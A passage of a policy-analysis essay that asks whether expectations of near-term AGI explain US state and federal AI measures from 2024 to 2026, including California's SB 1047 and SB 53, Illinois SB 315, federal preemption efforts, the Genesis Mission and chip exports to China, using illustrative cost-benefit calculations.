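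A lawmaker in 2024 who expected AGI in 2044 would have put the probability of near-term AGI close to zero. But the benefit of SB 1047 depended mainly on the probability that one of the next two generations of models would be able to help cause a critical harm. Suppose the bill imposed a burden of 20, had an everyday benefit of 5 from better security and whistleblower protection, and had an extra benefit of 60 if a dangerous model appeared. It was then worth adopting if the probability of such a model was above 15/60, or 25%. A lawmaker who put that probability at 30% should have voted for the bill, whatever he or she thought about AGI.

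A lawmaker could support SB 1047 without expecting AGI soon, provided they expected quick progress in a few dangerous skills. Someone who thought AI had peaked in 2024 would have had little reason to support a bill about the next generation of models. People who expect AGI soon usually expect dangerous models first, so it is hard to know which belief motivated a particular sponsor.

Supporting SB 53 required a much lower q than supporting SB 1047. If a law with lighter duties has a burden of 4, an everyday benefit of 3 and an extra benefit of 30 if a dangerous model appears, a lawmaker needs a q of only about 3% to support it. The legislature's findings also give a reason that does not depend on q: the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but their reports were inconsistent, and a common standard would make them more useful. A lawmaker who thought AGI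 was twenty years away could easily have voted for SB 53. The same is true of the amended RAISE Act, but the version that New York legislators passed in June 2025 required a higher q, for the same reasons as SB 1047.

Between 2024 and 2025, California's findings became more explicit about loss of control and cited progress that had already happened, which suggests that lawmakers had become more worried. Yet the duties became lighter as the bills moved from liability to transparency. If the legislature's beliefs had determined how strict the law was, the duties should have become heavier. The governors' willingness to impose costs on the industry better explains the change. Transparency was also a reasonable choice for people who were unsure about q, because incident reports help to show whether it is rising.

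The retreat is some evidence of what the governors believed. A governor who was confident that a model released in 2026 could kill thousands of people would probably have insisted on some power to stop it. Neither Newsom nor Hochul did, although both had ordinary political reasons to sign something. Their public statements are also consistent with not expecting AGI. The California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the bill as a way to advance the state's industry. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom stressed California's role "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Hochul wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI. I do".

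### Illinois and other states

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law is nearly identical to those of California and New York, except that it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a duty that California had dropped. The Illinois House had passed it unanimously in May (Crowell, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

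The vote came a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks, which gave legislators a real example of a dangerous model. They also had unexpected support from OpenAI, which endorsed the three states' common approach as the basis for a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI had fought liability in 2024 but evidently found nearly identical transparency laws tolerable, perhaps because one standard in several states is cheaper to follow than many different ones.

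The Illinois law's timetable does not suggest an emergency. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but audits begin only in 2028, to allow time for an auditing profession to develop. Legislators who expected the decisive models in 2027 would have had good reason to want at least a temporary arrangement sooner. Lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts have also proposed frontier-model bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks.

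### The federal effort to override state laws

Republicans in Congress tried to stop such laws before most of them existed. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trahan (2026) recounts in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the White House then failed to get a similar ban into the annual defence bill. The House's ban would have lasted until 2035, so anyone who expected AGI by 2030 should have expected it to arrive while the ban was in force. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the budget bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have opposed it, because nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Her objection rested on uncertainty, which is a reason to keep legal powers available under almost any AGI timeline.

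On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to reach the same goal by executive order. He told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules can override state laws like Colorado's AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

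The preemption effort is poor evidence of what the administration believed about AGI. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes Trump's stated premise that the country needed one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". An AGI sceptic who wanted less paperwork could agree with that, as could an official who expected AGI in 2028 and feared that state rules would let China build it first. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, describes competition with China as the administration's constant argument, and replies that California still has many of the world's leading AI companies a year after its law passed.

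Trahan has also worked with a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, on a federal law that would replace some of the state rules. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that their June 2026 draft would have restricted state laws for three years in return for federal duties on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful overall. That trade-off depends heavily on when someone expects AGI, because three years without new state rules is a short experiment if they expect it in 2046 but may cover the whole decisive period if they expect it in 2029.

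In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would leave most other state law in place. Obernolte said that AI was "advancing rapidly" and that regulation had to keep pace (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September.

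Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill. The new version would let states keep stricter laws, put independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, and allow the government to pause a model if its developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk. The power to pause models goes beyond SB 1047, which would have required the attorney general to ask a court. One of Trahan's reasons is the threat of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. A lawmaker confident that AGI is twenty years away would find this less convincing than the threat of a cyberattack. But AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so Trahan can point to something that has begun to happen.

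## The Genesis Mission and the science programmes before it

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025, is an American government programme to use AI, mainly to speed up scientific research, whereas the rules written in the EU, California and New York apply to companies that build AI. Earlier programmes are a good test of whether belief in near-term AGI lay behind the mission. If officials had already planned much the same thing, or had planned it for other reasons, there is less reason to attribute it to a new belief.

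This kind of evidence is limited because officials can revive an old plan for a new reason, and the old plan may itself have rested on a belief in near-term AGI. The Department of Energy proposed a large programme of scientific AI in May 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, so the proposal doesn't show what the department would have done if AI had stopped improving in 2022. The department's investments from before ChatGPT are better evidence of that.

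### What Trump ordered

The department runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. In the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), Trump told the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to build an "American Science and Security Platform" with five main parts:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- federal scientific datasets
- scientific foundation models, which learn from the data of a particular field and which researchers can adapt to many tasks
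- AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research workflows
- laboratories and production facilities where robots carry out experiments under AI direction

The parts are meant to work as a loop. A model might propose a new alloy, a robotic laboratory would make and test it, and the measurements would improve the model's next proposal. Wright chose Darío Gil, his under secretary for science and a former head of IBM Research, to lead the mission. In *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, Gil (2025) told a House committee that the work would get "better and faster with each loop".

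| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges of national importance |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review which laboratories can run AI-directed experiments |
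| 21 August (270 days) | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November, then every year | Report to the president |

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that these are mainly planning and coordination tasks. The department could meet most of the deadlines by producing an inventory or a plan, even though the dates look urgent.

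Trump mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence in the order, and gave no date by which AI would reach any level of ability. Congress put AGI into the defence law less than a month later, so the term was acceptable in Washington. Trump described an effort to solve "the most challenging problems of this century" that would be "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He set no end date for the yearly reports.

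A commentary published by CAFE, an American media company, assumes that the race for technological dominance Trump cited is a race to AGI, and argues that China is pursuing a different strategy. Trump did describe a race to develop AI, but the tasks he set are mostly about applying it. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) lists 18 challenges, none of which is to build a more general AI system. They include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, the design of nuclear weapon components and the analysis of 150 petabytes of space data.

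### A ten-year target

On the day of the order, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) described the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. Someone who expected AI to do almost any cognitive task by 2030 could have promised far more than a doubling by 2035, because research consists largely of cognitive tasks.

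The target is still ambitious by the standards of recent science. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* explains that research productivity has stalled around the world, as spending and the number of researchers have grown faster than discoveries. An official who thought AI was merely a good research tool might have hesitated to promise a doubling. Agencies also tend to choose targets they can defend, so the ten-year horizon is only modest evidence that officials expected AGI to be far off.

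### Supercomputers built before ChatGPT

The supercomputers are the oldest part of the platform. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first exascale computer, able to perform a billion billion calculations a second. ChatGPT was released the same year, but a machine of that size takes years to plan and build, so the department can't have built Frontier because of forecasts that followed ChatGPT. The department and its nuclear-weapons agency have since added two more exascale computers, Aurora and El Capitan.

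For decades, scientists used such machines mainly for simulation, which turned out to be a good source of training data. Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission* describes Gil's example of fusion energy, where a detailed simulation of a reactor can take weeks or months. Researchers can train a neural network, called a surrogate model, on the results of many such simulations. It then makes similar predictions thousands of times faster, so engineers can compare reactor designs in hours. A department with these computers and decades of data would have wanted surrogate models even if it thought AGI was impossible.

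### FASST, the 2024 version

On 7 May 2024, under President Biden, the Department of Energy announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Deputy secretary David Turk asked his audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry" (Axios, *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*, 2024).

Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, one of the initiative's architects, outlined the details three weeks later. AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) reports that he gave 11 examples of scientific foundation models, each of which would need around 100 people to develop and evaluate. He thought the department would need about 2,000 more staff in total and enough capacity for about 200,000 researchers a day. Building the models could "completely consume" the exascale computers at the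 department's science office, so the department would probably need new ones.

Stevens mostly cited a gap in the market. The department had huge amounts of scientific data, and leading AI companies had told him they were interested in training models on it but couldn't afford to. He also cited "massive competition" from Russia, China and the oil states. These reasons make sense under almost any AGI timeline. A plan for 11 specialised models also fits poorly with a confident expectation of AGI by 2029, since a general system might soon make many of them obsolete.

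FASST contained much of the later Genesis Mission. In *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Department of Energy promised to prepare its laboratories' data for AI, build new AI supercomputers and train foundation models, with partners from universities and industry. Energy secretary Jennifer Granholm expected breakthroughs "for decades to come". Trump's order puts more emphasis on AI agents and robotic laboratories. Unlike the order, FASST also aimed to study the safety of large AI systems.

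The two programmes had similar funding problems. Biden's 2023 order on AI gave the department a mandate to pursue FASST's objectives, but only with existing funds. A bipartisan bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, Utility Dive reported, but Congress did not enact it.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to create the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (Hendrix, 2025) presents the mission as consistent with that goal. Also in July 2025, Congress gave the department $150 million through September 2026 to organise scientific data and develop "self-improving" AI models, in a clause of a budget law that Sokhansanj and Arnold connect to the order. The applications Congress named were more efficient chips and new energy technologies, although "self-improving" may suggest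 the runaway improvement that some people fear.

### The China commission's proposal for AGI

Another possible precursor was explicitly about AGI. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI at the top of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part of that definition is much more demanding than the first.

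The commission wanted Congress to authorise long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under American defence-production rules, so suppliers would have to fill those orders first.

| | FASST, 2024 | China commission, 2024 | Genesis Mission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Scientific AI for research, energy and security | Acquire AGI before rivals do | Double the productivity of American science within a decade |
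| Main actors | Energy Department and its laboratories, with partners | AI, cloud and data-centre companies under government contracts | Energy Department and its laboratories, with partners |
| Money | Bill for $12 billion over five years, not enacted | Multiyear funding from Congress | Existing funds at launch |
| Priority over other buyers | None | DX rating | None |

Genesis closely resembles FASST in substance and has little in common with the commission's proposal except the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The timing of that comparison is some evidence of a link. Two commissioners discussed their recommendation with Axios (2025) early in February 2025, and Wright began to speak of a second Manhattan Project later that month, so he may well have heard of the proposal.

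But Energy Secretary Wright could easily have thought of the Manhattan Project without the commission. Several of his department's laboratories date from the project, and he made the comparison on visits to New Mexico and Oak Ridge, where much of the original work took place. Trump's order also mentions the project as a basis for the department's founding. No public document or statement appears to connect the order to the commission's recommendation. By November 2025, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had turned to other priorities, and the first recommendation in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is to create a new body to enforce export controls and sanctions.

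The lawyers Crossan and Franco (2025) propose a different origin in *Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery, National Security, Energy Dominance*. They think the order directly reflects the advice of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which wanted a single platform for laboratories, data and computing, but they concede that Trump did not cite it. FASST already had these elements in 2024, so the resemblance is weak evidence of the commission's influence. It does add to the evidence that people concerned with drugs and crops could want such a platform.

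### What Wright, Kratsios and Gil expected

Wright came closest to giving a timeline. On 28 February 2025, with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman beside him, he said that AI was "hitting critical mass" and would change the world "in the next several years", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. Three days earlier, he described the second Manhattan Project as "the very fast moving pace of AI", Grover (2025) reported. These remarks, made nine months before the order, suggest that he expected transformative AI fairly soon. But he did not define the change he expected, and AI could change the world without matching people at almost every task.

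Wright's other theme was China. He told reporters at Oak Ridge that China was "massively focused" on AI and that America could lose "Manhattan Project 2", according to the Nashville radio station WPLN. He proposed freeing entrepreneurs and building more, especially power plants. Wright had reason to emphasise a race that required more energy, since supplying it was his department's job.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made the most dramatic claim about speed, saying that the mission would shorten discovery "from years to days or even hours" (quoted in Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*). Cutting three years to one day is roughly a thousandfold improvement. Surrogate models already speed up some calculations by more than that, so the claim is not necessarily a forecast of superhuman AI, though it sounds like one. Whole discoveries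 also depend on experiments, which are harder to accelerate, so Kratsios may have generalised from the most impressive cases.

Gil has said the most about what he expects, and his views can't be classed simply as belief or disbelief in near-term AGI. He told the House committee that his sense of urgency came from "the rapid pace of the computing revolution" and from competition with China. In 2026 he defined success as 50 to 100 breakthroughs within three to five years, each comparable to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system behind the protein predictions that Sullivan had cited as an example of AI's speed. This is a bold near-term forecast, because a hundred such advances by 2031 would transform many sciences.

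Yet in Scientific American's interview *Darío Gil*, Gil also advised young scientists to ignore "AI luminaries and prognosticators" who predict the end of their professions. He said that expertise remains essential and that humanity won't run out of hard problems "any time soon". Someone who expected AGI by 2031 would find it hard to give that advice honestly. Gil did have a reason to be encouraging. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reported that he wants more students to enter science and has complained that the industry tells the story of AI badly. But he was willing to give timelines for other technologies, and told Scientific American that useful quantum computers of a new kind were "just a few years away".

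Gil's statements suggest that he expects specialised AI to become very powerful within a few years while human scientists still direct the work. The programme he runs matches that view, since it funds domain-specific models and teams that combine AI with scientific expertise.

### Money, partners and results

Trump's order could not create new money, and in seven places he made its tasks depend on available funds. McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that he committed no funding to the project. Scientific American pointed out that the order came amid massive cuts to federal research grants. The criticism is fair but slightly overstated, because Gil told Congress that the 2025 budget law had given the department enough to "kickstart" the mission.

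A programme without much new money has to take resources from other research. CSIS predicted that some scientists would lose funding or computing time, and warned that budget cuts and departures had already strained the department's workforce. A year later, Gil was still rejecting reports that his office had diverted research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

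In July 2026, the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments from over 15 agencies. The figure is hard to interpret because the agencies contributed datasets and facilities as well as research awards, and the White House did not separate new spending from existing programmes. On the same day, the Department of Energy named 278 projects in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories lead 87. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

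In October, the Department of Energy added $159 million for 12 larger projects, including a virtual copy of a fusion device and a system that runs particle accelerators (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) also reported $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship. Training young scientists takes years to produce results, so it would be an odd priority for an administration that expected AI to replace them by 2030.

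Companies supply much of the computing power. Power Magazine counted 27 industrial partners, including Nvidia, Oracle and AMD. Nvidia and Oracle were installing about 10,000 AI chips at Argonne, and AMD and HPE were building a similar cluster at Oak Ridge. The department planned a 100,000-chip cluster at Argonne for 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also collaborators.

The scientific results are harder to assess. The July and October announcements mostly give the numbers of projects and participants, and the teams chosen in July have had less than five months to work. Gil's most concrete example is a planning study of the Texas electricity grid that would require ten billion simulations. His team expects an AI model to cut the work from 20 years to two months, which would be very useful but is unrelated to AGI.

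### Existence, timing and rhetoric

The programme's existence can be explained without fast progress towards AGI. The department had the computers before ChatGPT, it had a similar plan in 2024, and AlphaFold had already shown what scientific AI could do. A sceptic could also expect a large benefit relative to the cost. Gil puts American spending on research at $1 trillion a year. If the mission made that research only 1% more productive, the gain would be worth about $10 billion a year, twice the commitments announced in July 2026. Companies would produce some of that gain anyway by adopting AI themselves, but even a fraction of it could justify a programme built mostly from existing resources.

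Beliefs about AI had more influence on the timing, though there were other causes. The budget law and the AI Action Plan both dated from July 2025, so a presidential order four months later was a natural next step. The deadline of 21 August 2026 for a demonstration also fell conveniently before the midterm elections. But scientific AI had been a departmental project in 2024, and in 2025 Trump made it a national mission with deadlines counted in days. Improving AI agents and Wright's and Gil's conviction that AI was moving fast probably help explain the change. Rivalry with China was another reason to hurry, and neither man's urgency depended on expecting AGI.

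The expectation of imminent upheaval is easiest to find in the rhetoric about Genesis, but the programme falls short of that rhetoric. The Manhattan Project had a single goal and its own wartime funding. Power Magazine points out that Genesis has no such single goal, and CSIS notes that it also lacks emergency powers. In *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, Zhang objects that Washington is lining up as a customer for technology it doesn't control. The China commission had given Trump and Wright a plan to follow if they believed that AGI might arrive by 2030 and give the first country to reach it an advantage like the atomic bomb. They instead applied the commission's Manhattan Project comparison, which they either borrowed or arrived at independently, to a programme much closer to FASST.

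## The same policies under officials with different expectations

Some of the officials who took over American AI policy in January 2025 doubted that AGI was near. The new officials inherited measures from people who took that possibility seriously. If they kept a measure while rejecting the forecast behind it, then belief in the forecast was not necessary for keeping the measure.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of officials' expectations, because much else changed at the same time. The presidency passed to a party that had campaigned against Biden's AI policy, and on the day of Trump's inauguration the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. A measure that ended in 2025 may have ended because a Democrat had signed it. A measure that survived is easier to interpret, because the new officials kept it despite a partisan reason to drop it. But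 they may have kept it only because AI models had improved.

### What Trump's officials expected in 2025

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He was referring to predictions that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. He argued that the models of five American companies instead performed about equally well, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialised. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

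Most of this is an argument against one company pulling far ahead of the others. It is a weaker argument against AGI arriving soon, because five companies could all reach it in the same year. Sacks also conceded that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, wrote more bluntly after GPT-5's release that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". *Yes AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, which quotes him, objects that people who make this argument rule out AGI only in the very near future, then make policy as if it were decades away. Another post, *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, warned that the model's botched release could mislead Washington into thinking progress had stalled.

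Vice President JD Vance is harder to classify. He told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. In a New York Times interview that May, excerpted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #117*, he expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy and compared AI to the cash machine, which had not put bank tellers out of work. But he also said that people could wake up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years, and did not know whether America could pause if AI got out of control, because China might not pause.

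Only Vance's remarks came before the main decisions of that summer. Sacks and Krishnan may have been describing a view they had held since January, or one they had just formed because of GPT-5. The three men also do not speak for the whole administration, since Energy Secretary Chris Wright expected AI to change the world within several years. Sacks has since left, and *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had taken over the role.

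### What they revoked and what they kept

| Biden's measure | What Trump's administration did |
|---|---|
| Executive order 14110, with reporting duties for the largest models | Revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| National-security memorandum NSM-25 | Left it in force until June 2026 |
| Chip rule of January 2025 | Withdrew it in May 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed it in June 2025 and kept its voluntary tests |
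| Order on AI infrastructure | Replaced it in July 2025 with an order to build data centres faster |
| Ban on sales of the best AI chips to China | Allowed the H200 in December 2025 but not the newest chips |

The revocation of order 14110 does not appear to be a direct result of different expectations, because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, months before Trump chose Sacks or Krishnan. The platform complained that the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", according to Shaw's *The National Security Memo on AI* (2025). Trump revoked it as the fifty-ninth item in a list of Biden's actions, lettered "ggg" in the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

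Three days later, Trump told his advisers to identify agency actions taken under the old order that might obstruct "America's global AI dominance", and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them. In the new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also called for AI free from "ideological bias" but gave no forecast of AI progress.

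A change in timelines is an even weaker explanation for the repeal because the order's reporting duty placed so little burden on companies. Even an official who gave near-term AGI a 5% chance should have thought the safety-test results were worth that burden. Trump's advisers either put the chance very close to zero or, more plausibly, cared about the politics of repeal and what the duty might lead to.

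Shaw's article is a useful check because he wrote it before most of these decisions. He tried to predict which parts of NSM-25 would survive under Trump based on party ideology, policy towards China and Trump's first term, without relying on anyone's AGI timeline. He expected the provisions on bias to go, and the work on energy and foreign threats to continue or grow. He thought the testing provisions might survive because they were voluntary, and pointed out that Trump had himself ordered NIST to plan standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI in 2019. Trump repealed nothing in the memorandum for seventeen months, but the wider policy of 2025 followed Shaw's forecast closely. If Shaw could predict that policy without knowing when officials expected AGI, their expectations probably explain little of it.

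### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration's main statement of AI policy, on 23 July 2025. Sacks signed its introduction, with Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, seventeen days before calling AGI overhyped. The three forecast transformative AI, promising an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", but gave no date and did not mention AGI.

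The plan nevertheless kept much of what Biden's officials had wanted. The White House wrote that the most powerful systems might pose new national-security risks "in the near future", including cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons. It told the renamed institute to test frontier models for these risks together with their developers, and told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. Officials also reasoned that, while America led, the dangers in its models showed what its adversaries would soon have. That argument requires fast progress in a few dangerous capabilities and a rival close behind, both of which Sacks could accept.

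The plan also contains a research programme on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output) and on methods for controlling AI systems. The practical reason given in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is that a system is hard to use in defence if nobody can predict its behaviour. People who fear a takeover by superintelligent AI want the same research. Dean Ball, the plan's lead writer, has argued for measures of this kind, which help with ordinary product failures as well as catastrophes. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 in 2025, after new reasoning models had impressed him, so at least one person behind the plan had raised his expectations of AI.

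Some passages fit a longer timeline. Officials wrote that the bottleneck was often slow adoption by large organisations, especially in healthcare, rather than the availability of better models. They also described AI as complementing Americans' work, "not replacing it". Yet they proposed to retrain people who lost jobs to AI and to set up a research hub that would plan for different levels of disruption. Biden's White House had done less about jobs, despite Buchanan's forecast. If belief in near-term AGI drove policy, Biden's administration should have done more about them than the later one.

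The Biden and Trump administrations' data centre policies differed mainly on energy. Trump's officials dropped Biden's emphasis on clean power and wanted to build even faster, because companies were ready to pay and both political parties wanted the investment. Trump left Biden's infrastructure order in force for six months, then replaced it on the day he released his AI Action Plan. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) lists the replacement with two other orders, one requiring politically neutral language models in government and one promoting exports of American AI.

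### The renamed testing centre

An early draft of the announcement about the American AI Safety Institute's future gave it largely the same responsibilities, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Officials also considered keeping "safety" in the name. The institute had been the body most likely to be cut after the change of government, since Vance had declined to discuss AI safety in Paris. The administration had also left the institute out of its delegation there.

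Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the final version on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. He directed the renamed centre, CAISI, to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also added the tasks of comparing American models with those of adversaries and looking for backdoors in foreign ones, which reflected rivalry with China. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, treated the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

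The word "demonstrable" probably matters most. Lutnick's list leaves out the tests for autonomous behaviour and automated AI development that Biden had ordered, though it does not forbid them. Officials who thought a rapid take-off was a myth would naturally drop those tests first.

The centre now has a third name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the duties of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally, which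 critics fear will let politics influence the findings. The centre still exists after the officials who founded it have left, but it has not gained the resources or independence that a government confident of near-term AGI would presumably want for it.

### Selling chips to China and the Gulf

The two administrations differed most on chip exports, and in the direction one would predict from their officials' expectations. When Trump's Commerce Department withdrew Biden's worldwide quotas in May 2025, it complained that they would have burdened American firms and insulted dozens of friendly countries. The department later authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, citing "continued American AI dominance". The new officials wanted the Gulf to depend on America, whereas Sullivan had wanted to avoid relying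 on the region for computing power.

The administration first tightened and then loosened controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 it added to Biden's controls by requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the old limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on stock it could no longer sell. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump, the company announced that the government would grant the licences. In August it agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. In December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which performs between six and seven times as many operations a second as the H20, with the government receiving 25% of the proceeds. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

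A longer timeline can support selling AI chips to China. If AGI is a few years away, every chip China lacks in that time may help America build it first. If AI will improve gradually for decades, a short lead matters less and market share matters more. The White House wrote in the Action Plan that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards. On this view, Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips and software leave Huawei, China's main chip designer, with fewer customers and less money to catch up. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

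Suppose that selling a chip like the H200 is worth 2 a year to America for ten years, through revenue and a weaker Chinese chip industry, and that help to China's armed forces costs 1 a year over the same period. If AGI arrives within five years, the lost lead costs another 50. Selling is then worthwhile when

20 > 10 + 50p, which is the same as p < 0.2.

An official who shares Sacks's view sells, and one who puts the chance of near-term AGI at 30% does not. This result depends heavily on whether Chinese customers stay with Nvidia. If they switch to Huawei after three years, the benefit falls to 6 and the military harm to 3, so selling is worthwhile only if p is below 0.06. Mowshowitz doubted that Nvidia could keep them for long, because almost any chip can run any model. Moving away from Nvidia's software takes effort, but Beijing can make companies do it, and in August 2025 it discouraged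 them from buying the H20.

Commercial motives could lead officials to the same decision even if they had no view about AGI. If officials also count a trade concession worth 15, the condition for selling becomes 35 > 10 + 50p, and even someone who puts p at 0.45 should sell. In practice, Lutnick connected the H20 licences to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. Shaw had warned in January that Trump might bargain with chip controls.

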